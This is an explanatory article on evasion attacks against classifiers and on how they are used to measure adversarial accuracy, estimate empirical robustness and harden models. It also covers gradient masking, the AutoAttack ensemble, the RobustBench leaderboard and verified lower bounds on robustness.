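# Adversarial accuracy, empirical robustness and adversarial hardening: three uses of attacks on classifiers

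## What are the three goals, and what does each ask of an attack?

An adversarial attack on a classifier searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers run such attacks on their own models for three purposes. The first is to measure adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed amount. The second is to estimate empirical robustness, the average size of the change needed to produce an error. The third is adversarial hardening, which adds the altered inputs to the training data to make the model harder to fool. In an appendix to *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (NeurIPS 2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues compare the three tasks and point out that the same approximation affects each one differently.

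A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. A digit recogniser has ten labels and a spam filter has two. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function to fit examples whose correct label y is known. The trained function then labels new inputs, and the attacks discussed here happen at this stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training process.

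In an example from Cascioli and colleagues, a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. Adding one month to an applicant's work seniority changes the model's decision, so the altered record is an adversarial example. Their formal definition has three conditions: the altered input x′ lies within a chosen distance of x, the model gives the right label for x, and it gives a different label for x′. The second condition is a convention, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that papers differ on it. Under this condition, an input that the model already misclassifies has no adversarial example, so whoever computes a score must decide how to count that input.

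### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ = x′ − x lists the change to each feature of the input. For an image, the features are the pixel values, which researchers usually scale from 0 to 1. Four measures of the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, are common. The table applies them to two perturbations of a 28 × 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels.

| Norm | What it measures | Two pixels change, by 0.3 and 0.4 | All 784 pixels change by 0.01 |
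|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | the number of features that change | 2 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 7.84 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The two-pixel change is the smaller one under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the larger one under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. So "the smallest change that causes an error" depends on the norm, and the choice of norm affects what kind of change an attack returns. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) describe the typical effects in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Minimising ℓ0 favours changes of any magnitude to very few features. Minimising ℓ1 also favours localised changes but keeps their magnitude down, ℓ2 gives small changes that are less localised, and ℓ∞ spreads a change evenly over the input. The data can also make a norm unsuitable. If every feature is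 binary, for example, every change has ℓ∞ size 1, so ℓ∞ can't distinguish one change from another.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of perturbation that an attack may use. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Researchers keep ε small because they assume that small changes leave the true label the same. Kantchelian and colleagues, for example, allowed changes to 28 of 784 pixels because they judged this too few to turn a handwritten 2 into a 6 for a human viewer.

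Such a budget is a rough approximation of what real attackers can do. A malware writer, for example, can change a program as much as he likes, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to support careful work and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that scores well within a norm limit may still fail outside it.

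Given a norm, each input x has a nearest adversarial distance d(x), the size of the smallest change to x that makes the classifier err. An adversarial example exists within the budget ε exactly when d(x) ≤ ε. If the classifier already gets x wrong, d(x) is 0.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two; for instance, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) divides black-box attacks further by whether the attacker sees the model's output probabilities, sees only its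 predicted labels, or must develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

The white-box setting is the natural choice for measurement, although black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a deployed product. The distance d(x) depends on the model and the input, not on what the attacker knows, but an attacker who knows less is less likely to find it. Vassilev and colleagues give testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works.

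### The three goals as formulas

Adversarial accuracy at budget ε is a proportion:

adversarial accuracy(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs)

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial accuracy, which it calls robust accuracy, as the main metric for this kind of evaluation. Each input is scored only on whether the attack finds an adversarial example within ε, so a smaller or more convincing example would not change the score. The attack therefore only needs to find an adversarial example whenever one exists within ε.

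In practice, researchers usually compute a classifier's accuracy against a particular attack rather than its adversarial accuracy. Dong and colleagues define accuracy against an attack as the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has altered them. An attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists, but any it does find is real, provided that someone checks that the altered input stays within the budget. Accuracy against an attack is therefore never lower than adversarial accuracy, and it is higher by the share of inputs for which an adversarial example exists but the attack didn't find one.

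Empirical robustness has no ε in it. Write d̂(x) for the size of the smallest adversarial example that an attack found for x:

empirical robustness = average of d̂(x) over the test inputs

(Researchers differ on which inputs belong in the average, and some prefer the median.) Here the formula calls for the smallest change that succeeds, so finding just any adversarial example is not enough. The example an attack returns is at least as far away as the nearest one, so d̂(x) ≥ d(x) for every input, as Scionis and colleagues point out. An attack that succeeds on every input can still give a poor estimate if its changes are regularly larger than necessary.

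For hardening, the quantity of interest is a loss, a number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss on the training inputs. Robust training, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe it, replaces each input's loss by the worst loss within the budget:

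choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The attack approximates the maximum inside the square brackets. Finding the true maximum takes a lot of computation, so adversarial training, the usual name for hardening in neural networks, uses the highest loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst case. The attack must also run repeatedly, because each adjustment of θ changes the model and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool it.

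Kantchelian and colleagues used more than 11 million altered images to harden a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of tests on single features. They built the ensemble over 1,000 rounds, adding one tree per round. In each round, they attacked the current ensemble to produce an altered copy of each of the 11,876 training images, then trained the next tree on the originals and the altered copies together. The attack pushed the model's output as far towards the wrong label as it could by changing at most 28 pixels, and the altered copy went into the training set whether or not it caused an error. Hardening can therefore use attempts that would count as failures when measuring adversarial accuracy or empirical robustness.

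### Two optimisation problems

Most attacks fall into two families, which differ in what they hold fixed. A typical classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Define the margin at an altered input as the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use this quantity because it is negative only when the classifier errs. The two problems are then:

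minimum-norm attack: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to margin(x + δ) < 0

maximum-confidence attack: minimise margin(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The objective of one problem is the constraint of the other. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls the second family "fixed-budget" attacks, while Dong and colleagues describe adversarial examples as having an "optimized" perturbation in the first problem and a "constrained" perturbation in the second.

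*Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey of robustness in compressed networks, gives projected gradient descent (PGD) as an example of the maximum-confidence family. PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and takes a step in that direction. If the step carries the input outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point before repeating the process. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues uses a similar step but changes the budget, ε, as it goes. It enlarges ε while the input is correctly labelled and shrinks ε once the input is misclassified. The input therefore moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps and settles near a point where the boundary is locally closest.

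A minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which is what empirical robustness requires. It also works for adversarial accuracy, since d̂(x) can be compared with any ε afterwards. Pintor and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one run covers every budget. A maximum-confidence attack tests whether the model can be fooled at one ε, and it fits the inner maximum of the hardening formula. It does not minimise the perturbation, so if moving further from x makes the model more confidently wrong, the attack will use the whole budget, even where a quarter of it would have caused the error. Cascioli and colleagues show digits altered by both kinds of attack, and those from the minimum-norm attack look more like the originals.

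A fixed-budget attack can also be used to find a distance by running it repeatedly with different budgets. If the attack succeeds at ε = 0.5, the next run uses 0.25; if that fails, the next uses 0.375, and so on. Ten halvings, each requiring a separate run of the attack, narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. Dong and colleagues use this kind of binary search, and Tjeng and colleagues note that it turns a method for answering yes-or-no questions into one for finding minimum distances.

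The choice of what to maximise also matters for the yes-or-no question of whether an adversarial example exists. If an attack finds the true minimum of the margin, its sign answers the question. Many attacks instead maximise the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose there are three labels. At one allowed point, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. At a second allowed point, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. The cross-entropy is higher at the first point, where the model is right, than at the second, where it is wrong. Even an attack that maximises this loss perfectly could therefore report the first point and miss the error at the second.

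### What a failed search proves

When an attack returns an adversarial example x′, we can easily check it by running the classifier on x′ to get its label and measuring its distance from x. If the attack returns nothing, the meaning depends on whether the attack is exact or approximate. Given enough time, an exact attack either finds the optimum or proves that no adversarial example exists. An approximate attack gives no such proof, so when it finds nothing, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one (a false negative).

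Kantchelian and colleagues built an exact attack and an approximate attack for tree ensembles. The exact attack translates the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Each test in a tree becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets a variable that marks whether the input ends up there. Constraints keep the tests and leaves consistent with one another and require the ensemble's total to change sign. A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance from x, and when it finishes, it has ruled out every smaller change. The approximate attack is much simpler. At each step it alters the one feature that moves the total furthest towards the other label, and it stops when the label flips. It can alter more features than necessary because it considers them one at a time and can miss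 pairs of changes that work only in combination.

The same approach works for neural networks made of piecewise-linear units. Tjeng and colleagues applied it to an MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so the network's adversarial accuracy at that budget is 95.62%, and a stronger attack could not lower it. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) states the general guarantee that any solution is a genuine adversarial example and that the absence of a solution proves the model robust within the stated limits.

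That guarantee can require a lot of computation. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the search is NP-complete for tree ensembles, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof converts 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying N clauses about true-or-false variables all at once, into a tree ensemble. Each clause becomes one tree, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and −N if it fails. The total is positive only when every clause holds, so a quick general method for finding an input with a positive total would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Ensembles trained in practice are often easier than this worst case, but exact attacks are still much slower than approximate ones. When Cascioli and colleagues ran 10,000 searches on an ensemble trained on MNIST, the exact attack took 23.9 minutes and an approximate one took 47.9 seconds.

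For that reason exact attacks usually run under a time limit, so a search can end in three ways: it finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that with a time limit an exact method behaves like an inexact one, because it resolves only some of the inputs. It still has the advantage that more time will resolve more of them. A timeout leaves open whether an adversarial example exists, so an evaluator who counts that input as robust makes the same mistake as one who takes a failed approximate attack as proof of robustness.

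Where exact attacks are feasible, they can also be used to check approximate ones. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, an approximate minimum-norm attack that follows gradients, on a small MNIST network and found that its adversarial examples were within 12% of the optimal distance. That is reassuring about small networks, the only ones on which the comparison was then practical. An overshoot of 12% may be quite tolerable when estimating average distance, but whether it is tolerable for adversarial accuracy depends on how many inputs have their nearest adversarial example just inside the budget. Exactness matters less for hardening, and a proof that an input has no adversarial example provides nothing to add to the training set.

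### Five inputs and two attacks

Suppose a classifier correctly labels five test inputs whose nearest adversarial examples are at distances 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20, and the perturbation budget ε is 0.06. Attack A is a maximum-confidence attack and uses the whole budget on every input. Attack B is an approximate minimum-norm attack that finds the smallest adversarial perturbation for every input except the third, where it overshoots slightly.

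| | True value | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Input 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Input 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Input 4 | 0.09 | none found | 0.09 |
| Input 5 | 0.20 | none found | 0.20 |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.06 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Mean distance | 0.08 | 0.06 (three inputs) | 0.084 |

Two of the five distances exceed 0.06, so the true adversarial accuracy is 40%, which is exactly what attack A gives. But attack A is nearly useless for measuring distances. It gives 0.06 for an input whose nearest adversarial example is at 0.02, and it gives no distance for inputs 4 and 5. Its three successes average 0.06. Each of those three distances is too large, but their average is still below the true mean of 0.08 because it leaves out the two inputs that are hardest to attack.

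Attack B comes within 5% of the true mean. Its only error is on input 3, where it returns 0.07 instead of 0.05, and this adds just 0.004 to the average over five inputs. But the budget, ε = 0.06, lies between those two values, so attack B finds no adversarial example for input 3 within the budget. The input is counted as robust, and the measured adversarial accuracy is 60% instead of the true 40%. A much larger error on another input could have left adversarial accuracy unchanged. If attack B had been right about input 3 but had returned 0.40 instead of 0.20 for input 5, the mean would have risen to 0.12, 50% above the true value, and adversarial accuracy would still have been 40%.

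Someone hardening the model at ε = 0.06 can use the three errors that attack A finds within the budget. Its failed attempts on inputs 4 and 5 are also usable, because the altered inputs have a higher loss than the originals. Attack B finds two errors within the budget, both only just across the decision boundary, and three outside the budget.

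## What does accuracy under attack prove about a classifier?

Missed adversarial examples can only raise the measured adversarial accuracy, as attack B's miss did in the five-input example. To see by how much, suppose we run an attack with budget ε on n test inputs. Each input then falls into one of three groups:

- R inputs that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change within ε
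- F inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, or for which the attack finds an adversarial example within ε
- M inputs for which an adversarial example exists within ε but the attack misses it

The true adversarial accuracy is R ÷ n. An evaluator can't tell R from M, because in both cases the attack comes back with nothing, so the evaluator counts everything outside F as robust:

measured accuracy = (n − F) ÷ n = (R + M) ÷ n = true adversarial accuracy + M ÷ n

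No input from R can end up in F if the evaluator checks each success and the classifier always gives the same label to the same input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the decision of a classifier with a random component may vary between runs, which changes even the definition of adversarial accuracy.

The published accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack, because later attacks may succeed on more inputs but can't undo the successes already found.

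The size of the error depends on the model as well as the attack. Write A for the true adversarial accuracy and m for the fraction of vulnerable inputs on which the attack fails. The error is then M ÷ n = m(1 − A), and the measured accuracy is A + m(1 − A). With m = 10%, a model with a true adversarial accuracy of 90% scores 91%, and one with a true adversarial accuracy of 0% scores 10%. For the same m, the error is therefore largest for the weakest models. In practice m also differs between models, so a ten-point gap between two models may come entirely from differences in how often the attack fails.

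### Why the first success is enough

An attack can stop at its first success within ε and go on to the next input, because a smaller or more convincing adversarial example would not change the score. If PGD fools the model at step 3 of 100, the other 97 steps have no effect on the score.

For the same reason, an evaluator can save computation when combining attacks by running a fast attack on every input and a slow one only on the inputs where the fast one failed. A second success on the same input wouldn't change the count. The order of the attacks affects the running time but not the final count, as long as each attack treats every input separately.

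Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks input by input in this way, rather than running each attack on the whole test set and reporting the lowest accuracy. For example, if two attacks each break 50 of 100 inputs, and 30 of those inputs are broken by both, each attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%. Together they break 70 inputs, so the accuracy is at most 30%.

### Why a search fails

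Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of a loss, so they can miss an adversarial example if they stop too early or if the gradient doesn't lead towards it.

The simplest cause is too few attack steps. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) compared two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, one trained without regularisation and the other with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they strengthened during training. Against PGD with 5 steps, the first classifier had an accuracy of 0.12% and the second 7.11%. With 100 steps, the second classifier's accuracy also fell below 0.1%, so it had seemed more robust only because its adversarial examples took more steps to reach.

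Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 usually converge within 1,000 steps, although in some cases researchers have needed a million. The doubling test catches a search that is too short, but not one that has stopped improving even though a higher loss is possible. Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different fixed step sizes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and the loss tended to level off below the values that a search with an adaptive step size reached.

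A second cause is a loss whose gradient vanishes. Let z_i be the model's score for label i (its logit) and p_i the probability that the model computes from the scores. For an input with correct label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i

When the model is almost certain of the correct label, 1 − p_y and every p_i in the sum are close to 0, and so is the gradient. If there are two labels and the correct one's score is 20 higher, the wrong label has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a computer can still represent. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the difference to 200 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But the rescaled model gives every input the same label as before,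 so its adversarial accuracy hasn't changed.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but an attack on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant also made PGD much more effective against this model.

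Non-differentiable parts cause a different problem. If a model rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary networks have a milder version of this problem. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a max-pooling unit passes on the largest of several values. The gradient is calculated for the current pattern of active units, but a step in the input can switch some of them. In one small network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that one step of size 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units.

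The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but replaces any part that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. A step that removes noise from an image returns nearly the same image, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a substitute that returns the image unchanged. The substitute can't create false successes, because the attacker still tests the altered input on the real model.

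Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. A designer may cause it on purpose, or it may appear by accident, as with the large scores above. Carlini and colleagues give several ways to detect it, most of which compare a stronger attack with a weaker one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a search without gradients breaks inputs that the gradient attack can't, the gradient attack is failing. It is also failing if one step works better than many, or if its success rate drops when the perturbation budget grows.

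If the attack budget is large enough, no classifier can do better than random guessing. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. If measured accuracy at that budget is higher than random guessing, the attack must have missed adversarial examples that exist.

### How much the failures mattered in 2020

Researchers already knew that some purpose-built defences masked their gradients, and Lee and Chandrakasan looked for the same failures in ordinary networks. To correct for vanishing loss, they aimed the attack at the second most likely label. They also replaced ReLU and max pooling with smooth functions when computing gradients. For searches that needed too many steps, they chose a starting point where the loss curves sharply. In benchmarks of the first two corrections, they gave the uncorrected attacks an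 equal number of random starts, so the gains didn't come from extra attempts.

The table shows some of their results for one architecture on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, and PGD takes several smaller ones.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, before and after correction | Accuracy under PGD, before and after correction |
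|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 21.90% → 5.94% | 0.02% → 0% |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% → 36.46% | 1.85% → 0.63% |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 31.50% → 9.86% | 7.50% → 2.25% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75% | 24.93% → 23.18% | 12.80% → 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% → 66.46% | 65.58% → 64.82% |

The largest corrections are to accuracies measured with FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues had already advised against using on its own. Accuracies measured with PGD needed little correction in most rows, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by less than a point. These results therefore give no reason to think that the robustness gained from adversarial training was an illusion.

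They are more worrying for comparisons between models. Several earlier studies had suggested that wider networks are more robust. When Lee and Chandrakasan compared a small network with one 16 times as wide, the wide network's adversarial accuracy was 10.14 points higher under ordinary PGD but only 0.41 points higher under the corrected attack. They also repeatedly pruned a network, removing its smallest weights and retraining the rest. Under the uncorrected attack, pruning appeared to lower adversarial accuracy by more than 25 points when they trained without weight decay, and to raise it by 3.5 points when they trained with it. Under the corrected attack, the loss was about 1 point and the gain less than 0.4. Someone using the uncorrected attack could therefore have concluded either that pruning harms robustness or that it improves it, depending on whether they used weight decay.

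### AutoAttack

An evaluator who has to diagnose each model separately may miss something or give up too soon. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test intended for anyone to run without choosing settings.

| Attack | What it looks for | Uses gradients? | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | the highest cross-entropy loss within ε | yes | one run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | an error towards a chosen label within ε | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong labels |
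| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that gives a chosen label | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong labels |
| Square Attack | an error within ε, by random search | no, only the model's scores | up to 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check. The search therefore starts wide and becomes more local as the steps run out.

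The second attack uses APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form,

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so large scores can't make this loss vanish. It is positive only when the model is wrong, whereas cross-entropy can be positive even when the model is right. The targeted version puts the score of one chosen wrong label in the numerator and changes the denominator slightly. The attack runs once for each of nine wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 is every wrong label.

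FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so it does more than adversarial accuracy requires. AutoAttack includes FAB because it searches differently from the other attacks, and counts its result as a success only if the change is within ε. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can find errors where gradient masking has made the other three attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In 48 cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the one exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and the original score came from an attack with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. The published scores were thus upper bounds on accuracy under attack, and were often far above the true value.

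None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 89.48% against APGD-CE and 35.82% against Square Attack, but 0% against both FAB and the targeted DLR attack. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, coming within 12 points of the best of the four on every model, while Square Attack fell as much as 70 points behind. Two attacks that do about equally well can still succeed on different inputs. On another model, accuracy was 31.19% against FAB alone and 33.61% against the targeted DLR attack alone, but 29.35% against all four together.

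Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one, and newer attack ensembles compete with it. Because AutoAttack's settings are public and fixed, a designer can intentionally or accidentally produce a model on which it fails.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run each part of AutoAttack only on the inputs that the earlier parts did not break. They set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 labels), and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A separate ranking on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

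The entry rules exclude models on which the standard attacks are likely to fail for reasons other than robustness. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the ranking, but they preferred reliable scores to a list open to every kind of defence.

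For models that meet the rules, AutoAttack also warns of gradient masking if Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. A model with a published accuracy of 52.4% prompted the addition of this warning. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Results from such additional attacks go into a separate column for the best known accuracy, meaning the lowest upper bound anyone has found.

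*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rankings. The largest group is the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm, which date from 2018 to 2024 and average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust model it lists in this group, with 75.28%, uses MeanSparse, a component added to a network after adversarial training.

In April 2026 the RobustBench leaderboard had a different model in first place, because it ranks models by the best known accuracy. An attack that used BPDA to get around the MeanSparse component had reduced the 75.28% to 73.10%, and the same network without that component led with 73.71%. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points under AutoAttack alone, but it appears to lower accuracy by 0.61 points under the adapted attack. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list shows a similar reversal. A MeanSparse network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66%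 of the network it was built on. All these figures are upper bounds, so they show that the apparent gain was unsupported, but not that MeanSparse does harm.

The leading model correctly classifies 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It gets 632 images wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 1,997. For the remaining 7,371, the score shows only that AutoAttack's four searches found no adversarial example.

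### Putting a floor under the score

A verifier can supply the missing half of the evidence. For each input, it tries to prove that no change within ε alters the correct label. Counting only the inputs with a proof gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy:

share proved robust ≤ true adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Some verifiers solve the problem exactly, as in the mixed-integer programs of Tjeng and colleagues. Others calculate a range that is certain to contain every score the network can produce within the budget. The input is robust if the correct label has the highest score throughout that range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the range may just be too wide. According to Croce and colleagues, these lower bounds often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained for verification.

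The gap between the two bounds is the share of inputs that neither the attack nor the verifier has settled. Suppose an attack breaks 300 out of 1,000 inputs, counting those the model already gets wrong, and we run an exact verifier on the other 700 with a time limit of one minute each. It proves 600 robust and runs out of time on 100, so the adversarial accuracy is between 60% and 70%. With a limit of ten seconds, it might prove only 520 and time out on 180, which widens the range to between 52% and 70% even though the model is the same. An evaluator who reports a single number would get 70% in both runs by counting timeouts as robust, but 60% or 52%, depending on the time limit, by counting them as failures.

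RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with both bounds on adversarial accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. A future attack could therefore lower the score by at most 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. But the network's designers gave up a lot of clean accuracy for this certainty, leaving it at only 44.73%. The model in first place may have a much higher true adversarial accuracy, but the leaderboard gives no provable figure for it.

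Better attacks can also narrow the range. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified lower bound of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its designers had measured 96.38% under attack, which left a gap of 3.06 percentage points between the bounds. AutoAttack found more adversarial examples, which lowered the upper bound to 93.96% and reduced the gap to 0.64 points.

When an exact verifier gives an answer for every input, the two bounds meet and we can measure how much an attack missed. For an MNIST network with an exact adversarial accuracy of 52.40%, Lee and Chandrakasan measured 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% under their corrected version. The share of inputs for which the attack missed an adversarial example, M ÷ n in the formula above, therefore fell from 2.56% to 1.69%. Their three corrections removed only about a third of the error on this network, and they say that other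 causes may remain.

Carlini and colleagues point out that even a complete set of proofs for the test set guarantees nothing about any other input. We can estimate the accuracy on new inputs from the same source, but as with any survey, the estimate may be too high or too low. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs and 0.5 points for 10,000.

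### A share of which inputs?

Suppose a model labels 80% of the test inputs correctly before an attack and 40% after it. Its adversarial accuracy is 40% if we divide by all the inputs, and 50% if we divide by those it got right at first. Both figures are correct and both appear in the literature, sometimes under the same name. To convert between them, we need the clean accuracy:

share of initially correct inputs that survive = adversarial accuracy over all inputs ÷ clean accuracy

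Croce and colleagues divide by all inputs. Their definition requires the correct label under every allowed perturbation, including no change at all, so an input that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure. The other figure is common in studies of attacks, because an input that is already misclassified needs no attack. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the attack success rate, which is also 50% in this example.

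The choice can reverse a ranking. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper on adversarial training, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The small verified network has 44.73% and 32.64%.

| | Share of all inputs | Share of initially correct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, 2018 | 44.04% | 50.5% |
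| Verified network, 2020 | 32.64% | 73.0% |

The 2018 network gives more correct answers under attack, but the verified network loses a smaller share of its correct answers. The first column is the relevant one for a user who needs correct answers. The second isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a poor classifier look excellent. For example, a model that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common labels. No perturbation changes its answer, so its adversarial accuracy is 10% on all inputs and 100% on those it classified correctly before the attack.

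Carlini and colleagues mention a looser convention, under which any change in the model's answer counts as an adversarial example. Under that convention, the "cat" model is perfectly robust on the entire test set, including the 90% of images it gets wrong.

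## How is the distance to the nearest error estimated, and which way does it err?

Like accuracy under attack, the distance d̂(x) that an attack finds for an input can be too high but never too low. The same is true of the average over n test inputs, provided that the attack succeeds on all of them:

average of d̂(x) = average of d(x) + (1/n) × the sum of the overshoots d̂(x) − d(x)

An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest error but never underestimate it, so errors on different inputs can't cancel out. The estimated mean equals the true mean only if the attack finds the minimum distance for every input. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used upper bounds because lower bounds require proofs, which are much harder to produce. They warn that an upper bound may not be useful if the attacks used to compute it are weak.

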